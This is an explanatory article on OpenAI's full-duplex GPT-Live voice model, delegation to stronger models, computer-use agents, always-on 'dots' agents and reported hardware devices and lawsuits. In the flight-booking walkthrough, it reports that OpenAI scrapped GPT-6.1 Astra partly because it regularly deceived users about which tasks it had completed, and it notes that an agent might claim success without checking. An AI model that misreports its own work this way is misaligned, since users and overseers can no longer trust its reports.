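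Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, processed sound directly in a single model. This made replies faster and preserved more of the information in the speaker's voice, but the user and the assistant still had to take turns. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes the weak point: a small separate program, the turn detector, had to estimate when the user had finished before the large model could start.

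The detector used silence to judge when a speaker had finished, and no wait time works well. If it waits for 0.7 seconds of quiet, every reply starts at least 0.7 seconds late, and someone who pauses for a full second to remember a flight number still gets interrupted. A longer wait would reduce interruptions but delay every reply further. Background noise could also trigger the detector.

The old voice mode was also much less capable than the rest of ChatGPT. It ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI executives acknowledged to Axios that this had limited users, who could not use the company's best text models by voice.

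### Listening and speaking at the same time

GPT-Live, the family of models behind the new ChatGPT Voice, is full duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. It has no separate turn detector. Sound flows into the model continuously, and many times a second the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt, or call a tool. It can also say "mhmm" while the user is still talking.

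This helps with pauses because the model can use the words as well as the silence. "I need to move my flight to..." is obviously unfinished, although the silence after it sounds like any other. The model still has to judge whether to speak, so *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, slightly overstates the case when it argues that full duplex makes the guess about turns redundant. OpenAI's help page warned in late October that ChatGPT Voice could still interrupt after a long pause or when it picked up another voice. But a wrong guess is less disruptive than it used to be, because the model is still listening when it starts to talk and can stop.

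Full-duplex models existed before GPT-Live. The French laboratory Kyutai released one called Moshi in 2024, and Nvidia built on it in January 2026. Google's Gemini Live already offered continuous conversation with camera and screen sharing, which GPT-Live did not have at launch. OpenAI's advantage was the more than 150 million people a week already using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features.

GPT-Live has to react several times a second, so it cannot spend half a minute thinking about a difficult question and passes it to a stronger model instead. OpenAI calls this delegation. When a voice session begins, the server also opens a session with the stronger model and loads the conversation so far, so that the model is ready before it receives a question. Delegated questions travel on a separate path from the audio, so the voice model can keep talking during a slow web search and work the result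 into the conversation when it arrives.

In July, the stronger model was GPT-5.5. Because it is separate from the voice, OpenAI can replace it without retraining the voice, and did so in September. 9to5Mac's Zac Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* that the voice mode could use the three GPT-6 models from 23 September.

Long conversations also cause a problem, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text and sound at once, and an open microphone steadily fills that space. Uberti and Malkani's solution is to condense the conversation in the background, load the shorter version into a second copy of the model, and switch over once the copy has caught up, so the user hears no gap. The condensed version presumably has less detail, though, so it may not include the exact words of something the user said an hour ago.

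### How fast and how good is the voice?

OpenAI has given few figures for speed. Uberti and Malkani promise "sub-second responsiveness" without specifying milliseconds, and their two more exact figures each cover only part of the system.

The new system delivers audio frames, the very short slices of sound that must arrive on schedule to keep the voice from stuttering, more promptly than the old one. Its 95th percentile for frame delivery matches the old system's 50th, so about 19 frames in 20 now arrive at least as promptly as the typical frame did before. Starting a call now takes one round trip between the user's device and the server instead of six. If a round trip takes a tenth of a second, that saves half a second at the start of each call.

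Before the launch, OpenAI silently ran GPT-Live alongside the old voice mode on a share of real conversations, and found that sending a session to a faraway data centre could also add delay at several points. So the "sub-second" response time probably won't hold equally everywhere. It also can't apply to the answer to a hard question, which takes as long as the stronger model needs, though the assistant may say "let me check" within a second.

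The July test results mostly reflect delegation, since GPT-Live-1 relied on GPT-5.5 for the reasoning in both benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting scored 84.2%, against 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, it scored 75.2% against 0.7%. Human ratings are better evidence about the voice itself. Raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode in 75.7% of matched conversations lasting five to ten minutes. That is a clear win, but OpenAI was about to replace Advanced Voice Mode and compared GPT-Live with nothing else in July.

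OpenAI published newer results on 10 September, when it opened the model to outside developers. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the model scored 30 percentage points higher than OpenAI's previous voice model for developers on Full Duplex Bench, a test of how a system handles things like pauses and interruptions. With GPT-6 Astra behind it, the model also ranked first on Tau3, which tests whether a voice agent can complete whole customer-service tasks, including some for airlines. Speak, a language-learning company, found that its tutor interrupted learners almost 80% less often than with turn-based systems. This result is the most persuasive of the three because it comes from a customer's own product and because language learners pause a lot.

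### How speech reaches the computer

In the desktop app, the voice model relies on ChatGPT Work or Codex to click and type. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document for the launch, the voice model itself lacks broad access to tools and cannot run code.

OpenAI's September announcement includes a short programming example of how such a connection can work. GPT-Live delegates a task with an identifying number. The developer's program passes the conversation's context to Codex, with an instruction to reply in two short spoken sentences. Codex does the task and returns text, which the program sends back under the same number for GPT-Live to say aloud. The desktop app may work differently internally, but it also has to match each result to its request, especially when several agents are running.

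A user starts a conversation with the Voice button or, Forlini reports, with a hotkey that works while other apps are open. On a Mac, the user can also share the front window, according to Android Authority, so that the assistant can tell which email "this email" refers to. The app needs permission to use the microphone, and may also need system permissions for screen recording and for accessibility, which lets one program control another.

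OpenAI's developer documentation, *Computer Use*, recommends that the agent connect to an app's data through a ready-made plugin wherever one exists. Otherwise, the agent operates the app on the screen, which OpenAI calls computer use.

Computer use is a loop, which Vaughan (2026) describes from a programmer's point of view in *Codex App Computer Use*. The agent captures the screen, reasons about what to do next, clicks or types, and captures the screen again to see whether that worked. It then goes on to the next action or, if the last one failed, can try something else. Each agent has its own cursor, so the user can keep typing in another window.

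The agent doesn't rely only on screenshots. In a hands-on test in April, MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* found that Codex could see more of the inside of Mac apps than a screenshot shows, and that it used screenshots and simulated clicks mainly as a fallback. This is easy to reconcile with Vaughan's account, since an agent can read an app's list of labelled buttons where one exists and use screenshots where it doesn't. The list is much safer because an agent working from a screenshot can mistake something else for a button.

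Codex is slow when it operates an app visually. *Codex 操控电脑的三种方式*, a guide to the ways Codex can operate a computer, explains that the agent has to look, decide, wait for the app to respond and then look again, whereas a plugin makes one direct call. OpenAI also bars the agent from logging in as the computer's administrator or approving the system's security prompts, and requires it to ask before using an app for the first time.

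### One request, from the microphone to the message

At eight on a Thursday evening, a traveller from London in a New York hotel room might say to her laptop, "Move tomorrow's flight home to, um, Sunday morning, and tell my sister when I'll land."

GPT-Live receives her words as a stream of audio frames. OpenAI designed the model mainly for one speaker at a time and says it may respond when people are talking to each other, so it may pick up the wrong voice if the television is on or a colleague is talking. When she says "um", the model has to keep listening. If it answers too early, she has to start again, which is annoying but harmless.

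"Tomorrow" is more dangerous, because ChatGPT Voice works out relative dates from the device's time zone. If her laptop is still set to London time, where it is already 1 a.m. on Friday, "tomorrow" means Saturday. With luck, the agent finds no flight on Saturday and asks her. If she has another booking that day, it may change the wrong one.

GPT-Live now delegates the job, along with anything it misheard. If she said "Monday" and it heard "Sunday," the agent can't detect the error. The second half of the request also depends on the first. Voice on the desktop can direct several agents at once, so if it gives the flight to one and the message to another, her sister may get an arrival time before the airline has confirmed the flight.

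Next the agent needs the booking reference number. With an email plugin, it can search her inbox for the confirmation. Without one, it has to look through her mail program on the screen, which takes longer and makes it more likely to pick out an old itinerary.

The airline probably has no plugin, so the agent works through its website in a loop. It finds the button for managing a booking, clicks it, checks that the right page has loaded, enters the reference and looks at the result. An advertisement may cover the button, or the site may have logged her out. The page may also load so slowly that the agent mistakes the old screen for the new one. Most of these failures are visible on the screen, so an agent that checks it after every click has a fair chance of recovering.

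Then the airline asks for another $140. OpenAI advises users to stay present for payments, and Codex may ask permission before any sensitive action. If she had made the request from her phone, she would have to approve it on the screen, because ChatGPT does not accept spoken approval on phones or on the web. This is awkward for an assistant meant to free people from screens, but a tap is less likely to happen by accident than a spoken "yes", which the assistant could pick up from a television. If she has gone to dinner, the agent waits for her approval, and the fare may change before she returns.

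Once the traveller approves, the agent should check for a confirmation page before it reports success, because wrongly telling her that her flight was changed is worse than giving up. It might still report success without seeing that page. In September OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the technology newsletter Platformer. OpenAI caught the problem before release and kept the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it considers much better aligned.

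To send the message, the last step, the agent has to know who her sister is, pick the right address, and convert the landing time to London time. A mistake is easy to fix in a draft, but in a sent message it can leave someone waiting at Heathrow on the wrong day.

### What OpenAI has added since July

The largest addition is dots, which are agents that start work by themselves. OpenAI released them on 29 September, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". In July, agents that look for things to do were mostly Brockman's forecast, although Codex already suggested tasks.

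Each dot has its own computer in OpenAI's cloud, so it can keep working when the user's laptop is shut. According to the fuller Japanese version of the announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), a dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and learns its user's preferences from feedback. People can reach it through ChatGPT, text message, Slack, Microsoft Teams, or voice call.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December, gives examples of what a dot might do unasked. It could notice that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check whether the shop matches prices, and start a refund request once the owner approves. Acting unasked is much closer to Jarvis than a voice mode that waits for instructions. It also differs from the event-triggered tasks ChatGPT Work offered by October, in which the user chooses in advance which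 event, such as a new email, starts a particular job.

Casey Newton of Platformer tried a dot around the time of the launch and was impressed. It turned down a radio show's request that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer. It also helped complete an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, looking through city websites and checking budget documents. The form is the strongest evidence of the assistant's ability, because the answers were in several places. Still, his testing was limited, and someone could check a draft or a form before it did any damage.

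The cost of running dots held back their release. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Altman said they used a lot of computing power. At first, OpenAI offered them on personal accounts only to Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month. On 2 December it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan, crediting efficiency improvements. Dots can now also sign in to websites with a password manager, which would help with the airline that had logged the traveller out. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that email addresses for dots and live help in meetings are still to come.

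Memory is harder to judge. An assistant that remembered for months would know in March which sister its user meant in October, and that the two had since fallen out. Dots should get better at this the longer someone uses them. But by early December no customer had owned one for ten weeks, so nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how well a dot remembers over a year, or whether it forgets things that are no longer true. The memory is also divided in places. In late October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* still described Codex's history as separate from ChatGPT's, and the voice mode could not look up files in the user's ChatGPT library.

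OpenAI has also made progress towards an assistant that works on every device. In July, people could direct an agent by voice only in the desktop app or on an iPhone linked to it. Since 23 September, they have also been able to do so in ChatGPT Work on the web and on phones, with plugins for email, calendars and Slack. If the user hangs up before a task is finished, the task continues in text. ChatGPT Voice also works through CarPlay, Apple's system for car dashboards. But tasks that use files on the user's computer still require the desktop app, and a user can have only one voice conversation at a time.

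The bigger limitation is vision. In late October, the new voice mode still could not take live video or share a phone's screen, so users who wanted either had to go back to Advanced Voice Mode. An assistant in smart glasses would need live video to answer a question like "what am I looking at?"

The September release for developers gives makers of glasses and other wearables part of what Brockman promised them. They can now build OpenAI's voice model, GPT-Live-1, into a product and choose which model handles the reasoning behind it. The release doesn't connect the product to the wearer's own ChatGPT.

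The price also discourages leaving the assistant on all day. OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute, or $3 an hour, for the voice layer alone, so keeping a session open for 16 waking hours would cost $48 a day. A sensible manufacturer would open a session only when the wearer speaks to the device. OpenAI also limits its own customers. In October, a Plus subscriber could talk for three hours in any 24-hour period, which is plenty for most people but too little for an all-day assistant.

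### Can it finish a long task?

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the errors are independent, and any one of them ruins the result. The agent would then have about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of completing a 50-step task and about a 13% chance of completing a 200-step task. To finish nine out of ten 50-step tasks, it would have to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

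Real agents do better than this because they check the screen after each action and can correct their errors. Improving these checks can help as much as making each action more accurate. If an agent catches and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps remain wrong, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 60% to about 90%.

But the checks work much better on some mistakes than on others. The agent can detect a click that missed its button because the old page stays on the screen, but a misheard date leads to a normal confirmation page for the wrong day. Such errors also aren't independent, since every later step can go smoothly and still serve the wrong goal. It would help if the agent read the date back to the traveller before starting.

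OpenAI's agents can work for longer than they used to. When Ars Technica tested the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser in 2025, its tasks tended to stop after a few minutes, a problem OpenAI says it has solved with ChatGPT Work. But an agent can work for hours and still produce a wrong result. OpenAI suggested that new users try ChatGPT Work on a task they already know well, which is good advice because someone who doesn't know the task may not spot a plausible mistake.

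The newest evidence on computer use is from September, when Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, called GPT-6 Astra state-of-the-art at it. This only ranks the model against others, and the best available model can still fail too often for someone to trust it to book a flight unsupervised. A more useful figure would be the share of ordinary 50-step errands on live websites that it completes correctly without supervision.

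Approvals limit the damage from mistakes in the meantime. Dots need their owner's consent for purchases, so the owner can catch an earlier mistake before it leads to a payment. But the owner has to read what they are approving, and an assistant that stops for consent ten times during an errand saves much less time than one that stops once.

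## Which devices is OpenAI reported to be making?

Brockman would not tell Stern what the devices were, so nearly all the information about them comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg and The Information have described a speaker in some detail, and a lamp, glasses and other wearables much more briefly. Claims about earbuds and a phone come mostly from people who follow Asian manufacturers. As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not confirmed any of these products.

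OpenAI had started selling one piece of hardware, though: Codex Micro, a $230 miniature keypad for controlling the Codex agent, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). OpenAI built it with the keyboard maker Work Louder, and the first customers received theirs in mid-July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, treats the keypad as an accessory for programmers and the speaker as the first consumer product from Ive's team, which seems right.

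### The speaker

The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI was considering a smart speaker without a display, along with glasses, a voice recorder and a pin. Nield, summarising the story for TechRadar in *These are the ChatGPT-powered AI devices that OpenAI might be working on*, warned that OpenAI might not finish all of these devices. OpenAI had also approached Goertek, an Apple supplier, about components such as speaker modules, according to brainai-pro's *OpenAI reportedly developing smart speaker, glasses, voice recorder, and pin* (2025). Those modules could be for a smart speaker, earbuds or any other device that plays sound.

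By February 2026, the speaker was expected to be the first device released. The Information reported that it would probably cost $200 to $300, citing two people with knowledge of the device. One of them said it would have a camera and could detect objects on a table or conversations nearby. It would also let people buy things using facial recognition similar to Apple's Face ID. The Information reported that OpenAI executives had given a presentation on the speaker in summer 2025, in which they said it could watch users by video and prompt them to do things that would help them reach their goals.

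Bloomberg's sources described most of the other features on 14 July, and 9to5Mac's *OpenAI’s first device will be a portable speaker with a camera* (2026) quotes them at length. A rechargeable battery would let the owner carry the speaker from room to room or leave it plugged in. OpenAI's staff call it a computer built for AI, rather than a speaker. Constantin writes that it would control household appliances, play media, respond to messages, draw on its owner's emails and have mechanical parts that move by themselves. It would run a more advanced version of the model behind the new ChatGPT Voice, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker*.

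In early August, Bloomberg described the speaker as a ring about the size of an ice-hockey puck. OpenAI had discussed a price of $300 to $400, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s first gadget is a $300 doughnut-shaped speaker that moves*. Stuff (2026) gives the size as 7.6 cm and compares the speaker to early versions of Amazon's Echo, apart from the hole in the middle. The shell is metal.

Accounts of the August report differ on whether the device moves. Stuff calls earlier rumours of a "movable" device overblown, while The Next Web and TechSpot both describe moving parts. The speaker most likely has moving parts but cannot travel around a room. The reported price is also $100 higher than in February. OpenAI may have chosen more expensive materials, or the two outlets' sources may have heard about different stages of the same discussion.

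*Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had settled the design of the first device by late July. If so, Bloomberg's August description is probably close to what OpenAI will sell. The article also reports that the hardware team had more than 400 employees, compared with the roughly 200 that The Information counted in February.

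The Information and Bloomberg each spoke to several people, and both describe the first product as a screenless speaker with a camera, so the speaker is very likely real. OpenAI has said much less on record. In a trademark case that iyO brought against OpenAI, hardware chief Tang Tan stated that the first device was neither an "in-ear device" nor a "wearable", according to heise's *OpenAI's AI gadget will arrive in 2027*. That is consistent with a speaker, but also with other devices, such as a lamp.

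### What could the speaker do that a phone app cannot?

Much of the list is software that already runs on a phone. ChatGPT's phone app can search a user's email and hold a conversation, and other apps can switch on the lights. New hardware helps mainly when the phone is in the wrong place, or when Apple or Google restricts what an app can do in the background.

The camera is the best example. A speaker on the worktop could use it to tell someone with raw chicken on their hands whether the pan is hot enough. A phone could do this too if its owner propped it up and started a video session, but few people would leave one propped up all day. A speaker with its camera already on could also warn, without being asked, that a pot is about to boil over. BGR's *OpenAI's First Device Might Have Been Revealed* reports that the device would learn each person's habits to anticipate their needs. The new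 ChatGPT Voice would need live video for that, which it still lacked in late October.

Face recognition matters more on a speaker than on a phone because a whole household shares the speaker. The assistant could use it to work out whose calendar someone means by "my calendar". It would also give a device without a screen a way to authorise purchases, which users approve with a tap in ChatGPT's phone app. But a matching face only proves that the right person is in the room, so the speaker would still have to read out the item and the price and wait for an answer.

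According to TechSpot, the speaker's lights come on when it is listening and its parts move when it is responding. In a full-duplex conversation, the assistant may be silent because it is listening or because it is waiting for a slow agent, and a person could see which from across the kitchen. A phone can also show this, but only to someone looking at its screen.

Bloomberg's sources also wanted the movement to create "a sense that it is alive". Quiroz-Gutierrez compares the speaker to ElliQ, a companion with moving parts that Intuition Robotics released in 2022 for older adults. ElliQ looks like a desk lamp and starts conversations several times a day with a joke or a question. OpenAI is aiming at busy people, who may have less patience for a device that does this.

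With a battery, a household could move one speaker between rooms instead of buying an ordinary smart speaker for each. The battery gives the speaker no advantage over a phone, which its owner can already carry anywhere.

### The lamp, glasses, pin and recorder

Palazzolo and Liu reported in February that OpenAI had built prototypes of a smart lamp but may never sell one. OpenAI may have tried a lamp because lamps have a permanent power supply and a good view of a desk.

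The Information mentioned glasses in both September 2025 and February 2026, with mass production unlikely before 2028, according to Reuters' *OpenAI developing AI devices including smart speaker, The Information reports* (2026). Altman is uncomfortable talking to people who wear cameras, which makes glasses less likely, but he has time to change his mind before 2028.

The pin was also on the September 2025 list. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had "explored" wearables, including a pendant. "Explored" could mean anything from a sketch to a working model. When Axios asked Lehane in January about the first device, he declined to say whether it was a pin, an earpiece or something else.

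The evidence for the voice recorder is even weaker. The Information listed the recorder in September 2025 but named only the speaker, glasses and lamp in February. OpenAI may have dropped the recorder or moved its function into another device, since a speaker that follows nearby conversations could also record them.

### The earbuds and the pen

The earbud report comes from one anonymous leaker, Smart Pikachu, who had earlier shared information about unreleased Apple products. Gizmodo quotes the leaker's post of 12 January 2026, which describes a "special audio product", code-named Sweetpea, to replace Apple's AirPods. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Sweetpea" AI wearable allegedly takes aim at Apple's Airpods*, two capsules would sit behind the ears and run on a chip as advanced as a phone's. A diagram shows a sensor for muscle signals, which might let the wearer give commands without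 speaking. OpenAI would launch the product in September and make 40 to 50 million units in the first year.

September passed without a launch. Tan's statement also counts against the leak, but it covered only the first device, so earbuds could still follow. The leaker claimed that OpenAI had moved production from the manufacturer Luxshare to its larger rival Foxconn. Wareable's *Supply chain rumors suggest OpenAI is moving production to Vietnam* took this as a sign that the earbuds were past the prototype stage. However, the claim about the move comes from the same leak, so it cannot confirm the rest of it.

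Smart Pikachu also said that Foxconn was preparing for five OpenAI devices by the end of 2028, including a pen called Gumdrop. Bloomberg's sources later counted "roughly five" products too, which gives the leak a little support. But neither Smart Pikachu nor Bloomberg has published a full list, and they may not be the same five.

### The phone

Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst known for reports on Apple's suppliers, wrote in April 2026 that Luxshare was the only manufacturer working with OpenAI on a phone, planned for mass production in 2028. Android Authority linked the project that month to the chip companies Qualcomm and MediaTek. By May, Kuo was describing a custom MediaTek processor with two units dedicated to AI, and a camera meant mainly to help the AI understand its surroundings. He estimated sales of up to 30 million phones across 2027 and 2028, according to *OpenAI's first smartphone could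 launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer* (Keverenge, 2026).

Kuo expects agents to replace apps. For example, the owner would ask for a later flight, and an agent would deal with the airline without the owner opening the airline's app. On its own phone, OpenAI, rather than Apple or Google, would decide what the agent could see and how long it could run in the background. Keverenge points out that the operating system is still unknown. A version of Android would run existing apps, but if the system were entirely new, OpenAI would have to persuade developers to support it. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI’s Reported AI Phone*, sees the project as part of a contest over who controls the next generation of computing interfaces.

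The newest reports contradict part of Kuo's account. On 18 November a supply-chain source told National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that Luxshare had not taken on the assembly, possibly because it needed its resources elsewhere. The next day Securities Times reported that the order had gone to FIH Mobile, a Foxconn subsidiary. Luxshare may still supply components. OpenAI and Foxconn have not confirmed the order.

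*AI firms planning to launch phones to rival Apple, Samsung, and others* (Shaik, 2026) reports that Qualcomm's chief executive said in October that some AI firms had started work on phones. Qualcomm sells phone chips, so he probably knows, but his statement is only weak support for OpenAI's phone in particular. In July, Bloomberg's sources described a longer-term plan for a mobile device "capable of replacing the smartphone", which could be the same project. If so, OpenAI's ambitions have grown since May 2025, when Altman described a device that people would own in addition to a phone.

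| Product | Who reported it | Kind of source | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The Information, September 2025 and February 2026; Bloomberg, July and August 2026 | Several unnamed people with knowledge of the plans | Brockman neither confirmed nor denied it |
| Lamp | The Information, February 2026 | Unnamed | Not confirmed |
| Glasses | The Information, September 2025 and February 2026 | Unnamed | Not confirmed; Altman dislikes talking to people who wear cameras |
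| Pin or pendant | The Information, September 2025; Bloomberg, July 2026 | Unnamed | Not confirmed; Tan ruled out a wearable as the first device |
| Voice recorder | The Information, September 2025 | Unnamed | Not confirmed |
| Earbuds (Sweetpea) | Smart Pikachu, January 2026 | One anonymous leaker | Not confirmed; Tan ruled out an in-ear or wearable first device |
| Pen (Gumdrop) | Smart Pikachu, January 2026 | One anonymous leaker | Not confirmed |
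| Phone | Kuo, April and May 2026; Securities Times and Cailian Press, November 2026 | A named analyst and unnamed supply-chain sources | Not confirmed |

### Would enough people buy the speaker?

Humane's AI Pin is the usual cautionary example for AI devices. Two former Apple employees founded the company, raised $241 million, and released the clip-on device in 2024, advertising it as an alternative to the smartphone. Critics complained that it was slow and overheated. HP bought Humane for $116 million in 2025 and discontinued the pin. The Rabbit r1 AI gadget also flopped. Ive called early AI gadgets "very poor products" in a 2025 interview, according to *OpenAI's Ambitions Just Became Crystal Clear*.

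OpenAI's speaker should avoid some of Humane's problems. It doesn't have to be light enough to wear on a shirt, so its designers have more room for a battery and cooling, and most homes have a decent internet connection. It can also be worth owning without replacing the phone. But like Humane's customers, OpenAI's will already have a phone that can do most of the same jobs.

Smart speakers have a poor commercial record even when they sell well. The Next Web notes that Amazon and Google dominate the market and that the devices have rarely made a profit. In *Smart speakers could help OpenAI lose even more money*, Bonifacic (2026) was equally doubtful about OpenAI's chances.

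OpenAI would also pay for every conversation after the sale. At the price it charges developers for the voice model, twenty minutes a day would come to $365 a year, about the price of the speaker. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but even at a quarter of that rate, four years of conversation would cost as much as the speaker sells for, not counting the hardware or the stronger model that answers the hard questions. A subscription would cover these costs, but customers would then pay even more for an already expensive speaker.

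OpenAI's competitors Amazon and Google have already added AI to their existing home speakers, and in June 2026 Google released a new one designed for Gemini. Apple is developing a smart home display but in March postponed its launch until later in the year because the new Siri was not ready, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026). CE Pro's *OpenAI Reportedly Developing Screen-Free AI Companion for Smart Home* expects OpenAI to compete directly with all three. Tom's Guide's *Forget the HomePod* predicts a "steep climb" against Apple, Meta and Google. Competition looks strongest in glasses, where Meta leads the market and Apple reportedly plans to release a pair in 2027, a year before OpenAI's could enter mass production.

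Still, none of these companies has made a home assistant good enough to keep OpenAI from competing. Reviewers of Google's speaker liked its more natural conversation but found that it ignored some questions and could get confused. A clearly better assistant could win customers, and GPT-Live's results suggest that OpenAI might have one. But customers can get the same kind of voice in ChatGPT's phone app, and OpenAI sells GPT-Live-1 to other manufacturers, who could put it in a cheaper speaker.

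OpenAI's best advantage over Humane is ChatGPT's audience of about a billion people. If one user in a hundred bought a speaker at $350, OpenAI would take in $3.5 billion, a little over half of io's value when OpenAI bought it. Reaching Altman's target of 100 million devices would require one user in ten to buy one. However, the app has a free version, so its popularity is a poor guide to how many people would pay $350 for a speaker.

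Ive's record is also a reason for optimism, although he built it at Apple, with Steve Jobs and an experienced manufacturing organisation. OpenAI has to build its manufacturing from scratch, and Ive works from a separate firm, LoveFrom. According to Palazzolo and Liu, OpenAI's device team has found LoveFrom slow to revise designs and secretive about how it makes them. LoveFrom's most notable project outside OpenAI is Ferrari's first electric car, the Luce, which got mixed reviews in May. A former colleague told Forlini and Herrera that Ive pushed his team further than many thought necessary, but that this always made the product better.

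OpenAI may be willing to lose money on the speaker. Forlini and Herrera argue that hardware would keep people using OpenAI's models even when a rival's are just as good, and would prevent competitors from cutting OpenAI off from those users. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told them that OpenAI was "being forced to build hardware" to get more control over the user experience. These advantages for OpenAI don't give customers a reason to buy the speaker.

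Bloomberg's July report gave cooking help, music and company while doing the laundry as example uses for the speaker. A phone or a cheaper speaker already handles those fairly well, so buyers will need a better reason to get one. The speaker could justify its price by detecting what is happening in the room and helping before anyone asks, but people would have to accept a camera monitoring them at home.

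## When will the first device arrive, and could the courts delay it?

OpenAI told a federal court in February 2026 that its first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027. It had separately promised to publicly show the device in the second half of 2026, but as of early December it does not appear to have done so. Apple's trade-secrets lawsuit could delay the sale further, although the order Apple requested in August reportedly concerns the information OpenAI can use, not the products it can sell.

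### Unveiling and shipping

Ive helped design the first iPhone, which Apple unveiled in January 2007 and started selling at the end of June, and the Apple Watch, which it unveiled in September 2014 and started selling the following April. A company with nothing similar on the market loses little by announcing early, because it has no older model for customers to stop buying.

In January 2026, Lehane told Axios that the first device was "on track" for the second half of the year, but he was referring only to an unveiling. In a court filing on 9 February, OpenAI said the device "will not ship to customers before the end of February 2027", as quoted by Complex. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, added that the company had not yet created any packaging for it. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026) treats this as a delay, because OpenAI had originally aimed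 to ship by the end of 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops 'io' Branding for Planned AI Hardware* describes the earlier public target as an unveiling in the second half of 2026, which OpenAI could still have met. Both accounts are defensible, but measured against Altman's original goal of a release by late 2026, the device will be at least two months late.

The February date is only a minimum, so OpenAI would not contradict it by shipping in 2028. It is still the best evidence on timing, because a company risks penalties for misleading a judge but not for an executive telling a journalist "soon". OpenAI did have a reason to stress how far off the device was. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped 'Io' Name* (2026) reports that the company was asking the court to postpone an April hearing about the product's name until January 2027, and such a hearing is less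 urgent if nobody can buy the product yet. But OpenAI is unlikely to have told the judge otherwise if it had been planning to sell the device in 2026.

In *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, Horne (2026) cited Bloomberg's 14 July report that OpenAI planned to unveil the speaker in 2026 and release it in 2027, and warned that this could change. Eight days later, Forlini and Herrera wrote that the device could ship as early as 2027. When Brockman said "soon" at the end of July, he could therefore have meant an unveiling within five months or a sale at least seven months away. In August, Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* summarised a newer Bloomberg report and still gave 2027 as the possible launch year.

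Lehane's window for unveiling the device ends on 31 December. If OpenAI misses it, the company could still unveil the device in January 2027 and ship it in March. But if OpenAI waits as long between unveiling and sale as Apple did with the first iPhone, the device would go on sale in about June 2027 even if OpenAI unveiled it in mid-December.

### The lawsuit over the name "io"

OpenAI gave the February date in a trademark case unrelated to Apple. The start-up iyO, which is developing a $999 in-ear device, sued in June 2025, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the purchase of io. It argued that customers would confuse the two names, which sound exactly alike. Judge Trina Thompson temporarily barred OpenAI from using "io" that month, and an appeals court agreed with her in December. Her *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern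 District of California, 2026), issued on 23 April, extended the ban until the end of the case.

This ban should hardly affect the launch. OpenAI had decided in February to drop the name, and it had no packaging to reprint.

Thompson's reasoning matters more because she rejected an argument similar to one OpenAI later made against Apple. OpenAI told her that an injunction was unnecessary because it had already given up the name. She replied that a defendant who stops voluntarily must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur, and that OpenAI had not done so. One reason was that OpenAI had failed to answer questions about eight trademark applications for similar names, filed by Weynorth Limited. The order does not establish whether Weynorth is connected to OpenAI.

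The case could still affect the product itself. In March, iyO added claims of trade-secret theft and named OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, as a defendant, according to MacTech's *Federal court issues preliminary injunction against OpenAI* (2026). The two sides had until 4 December to finish gathering evidence, so a trial before March 2027 looks unlikely.

### What Apple accuses OpenAI of

Apple filed its own suit on 10 July 2026 in San Jose, about two weeks before Brockman's interview with Stern came out. The defendants are Tan, Chang Liu (an engineer), io, OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and the OpenAI company that the foundation controls. Ive, LoveFrom and Altman are not defendants.

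Apple's main claim is under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. The law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, provided its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. It does not protect an engineer's general skill, even if acquired at Apple. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, so the court will have to distinguish their general skills from information they had no right to take or share. Apple also accuses Tan and Liu of breaking the confidentiality agreements they signed as employees.

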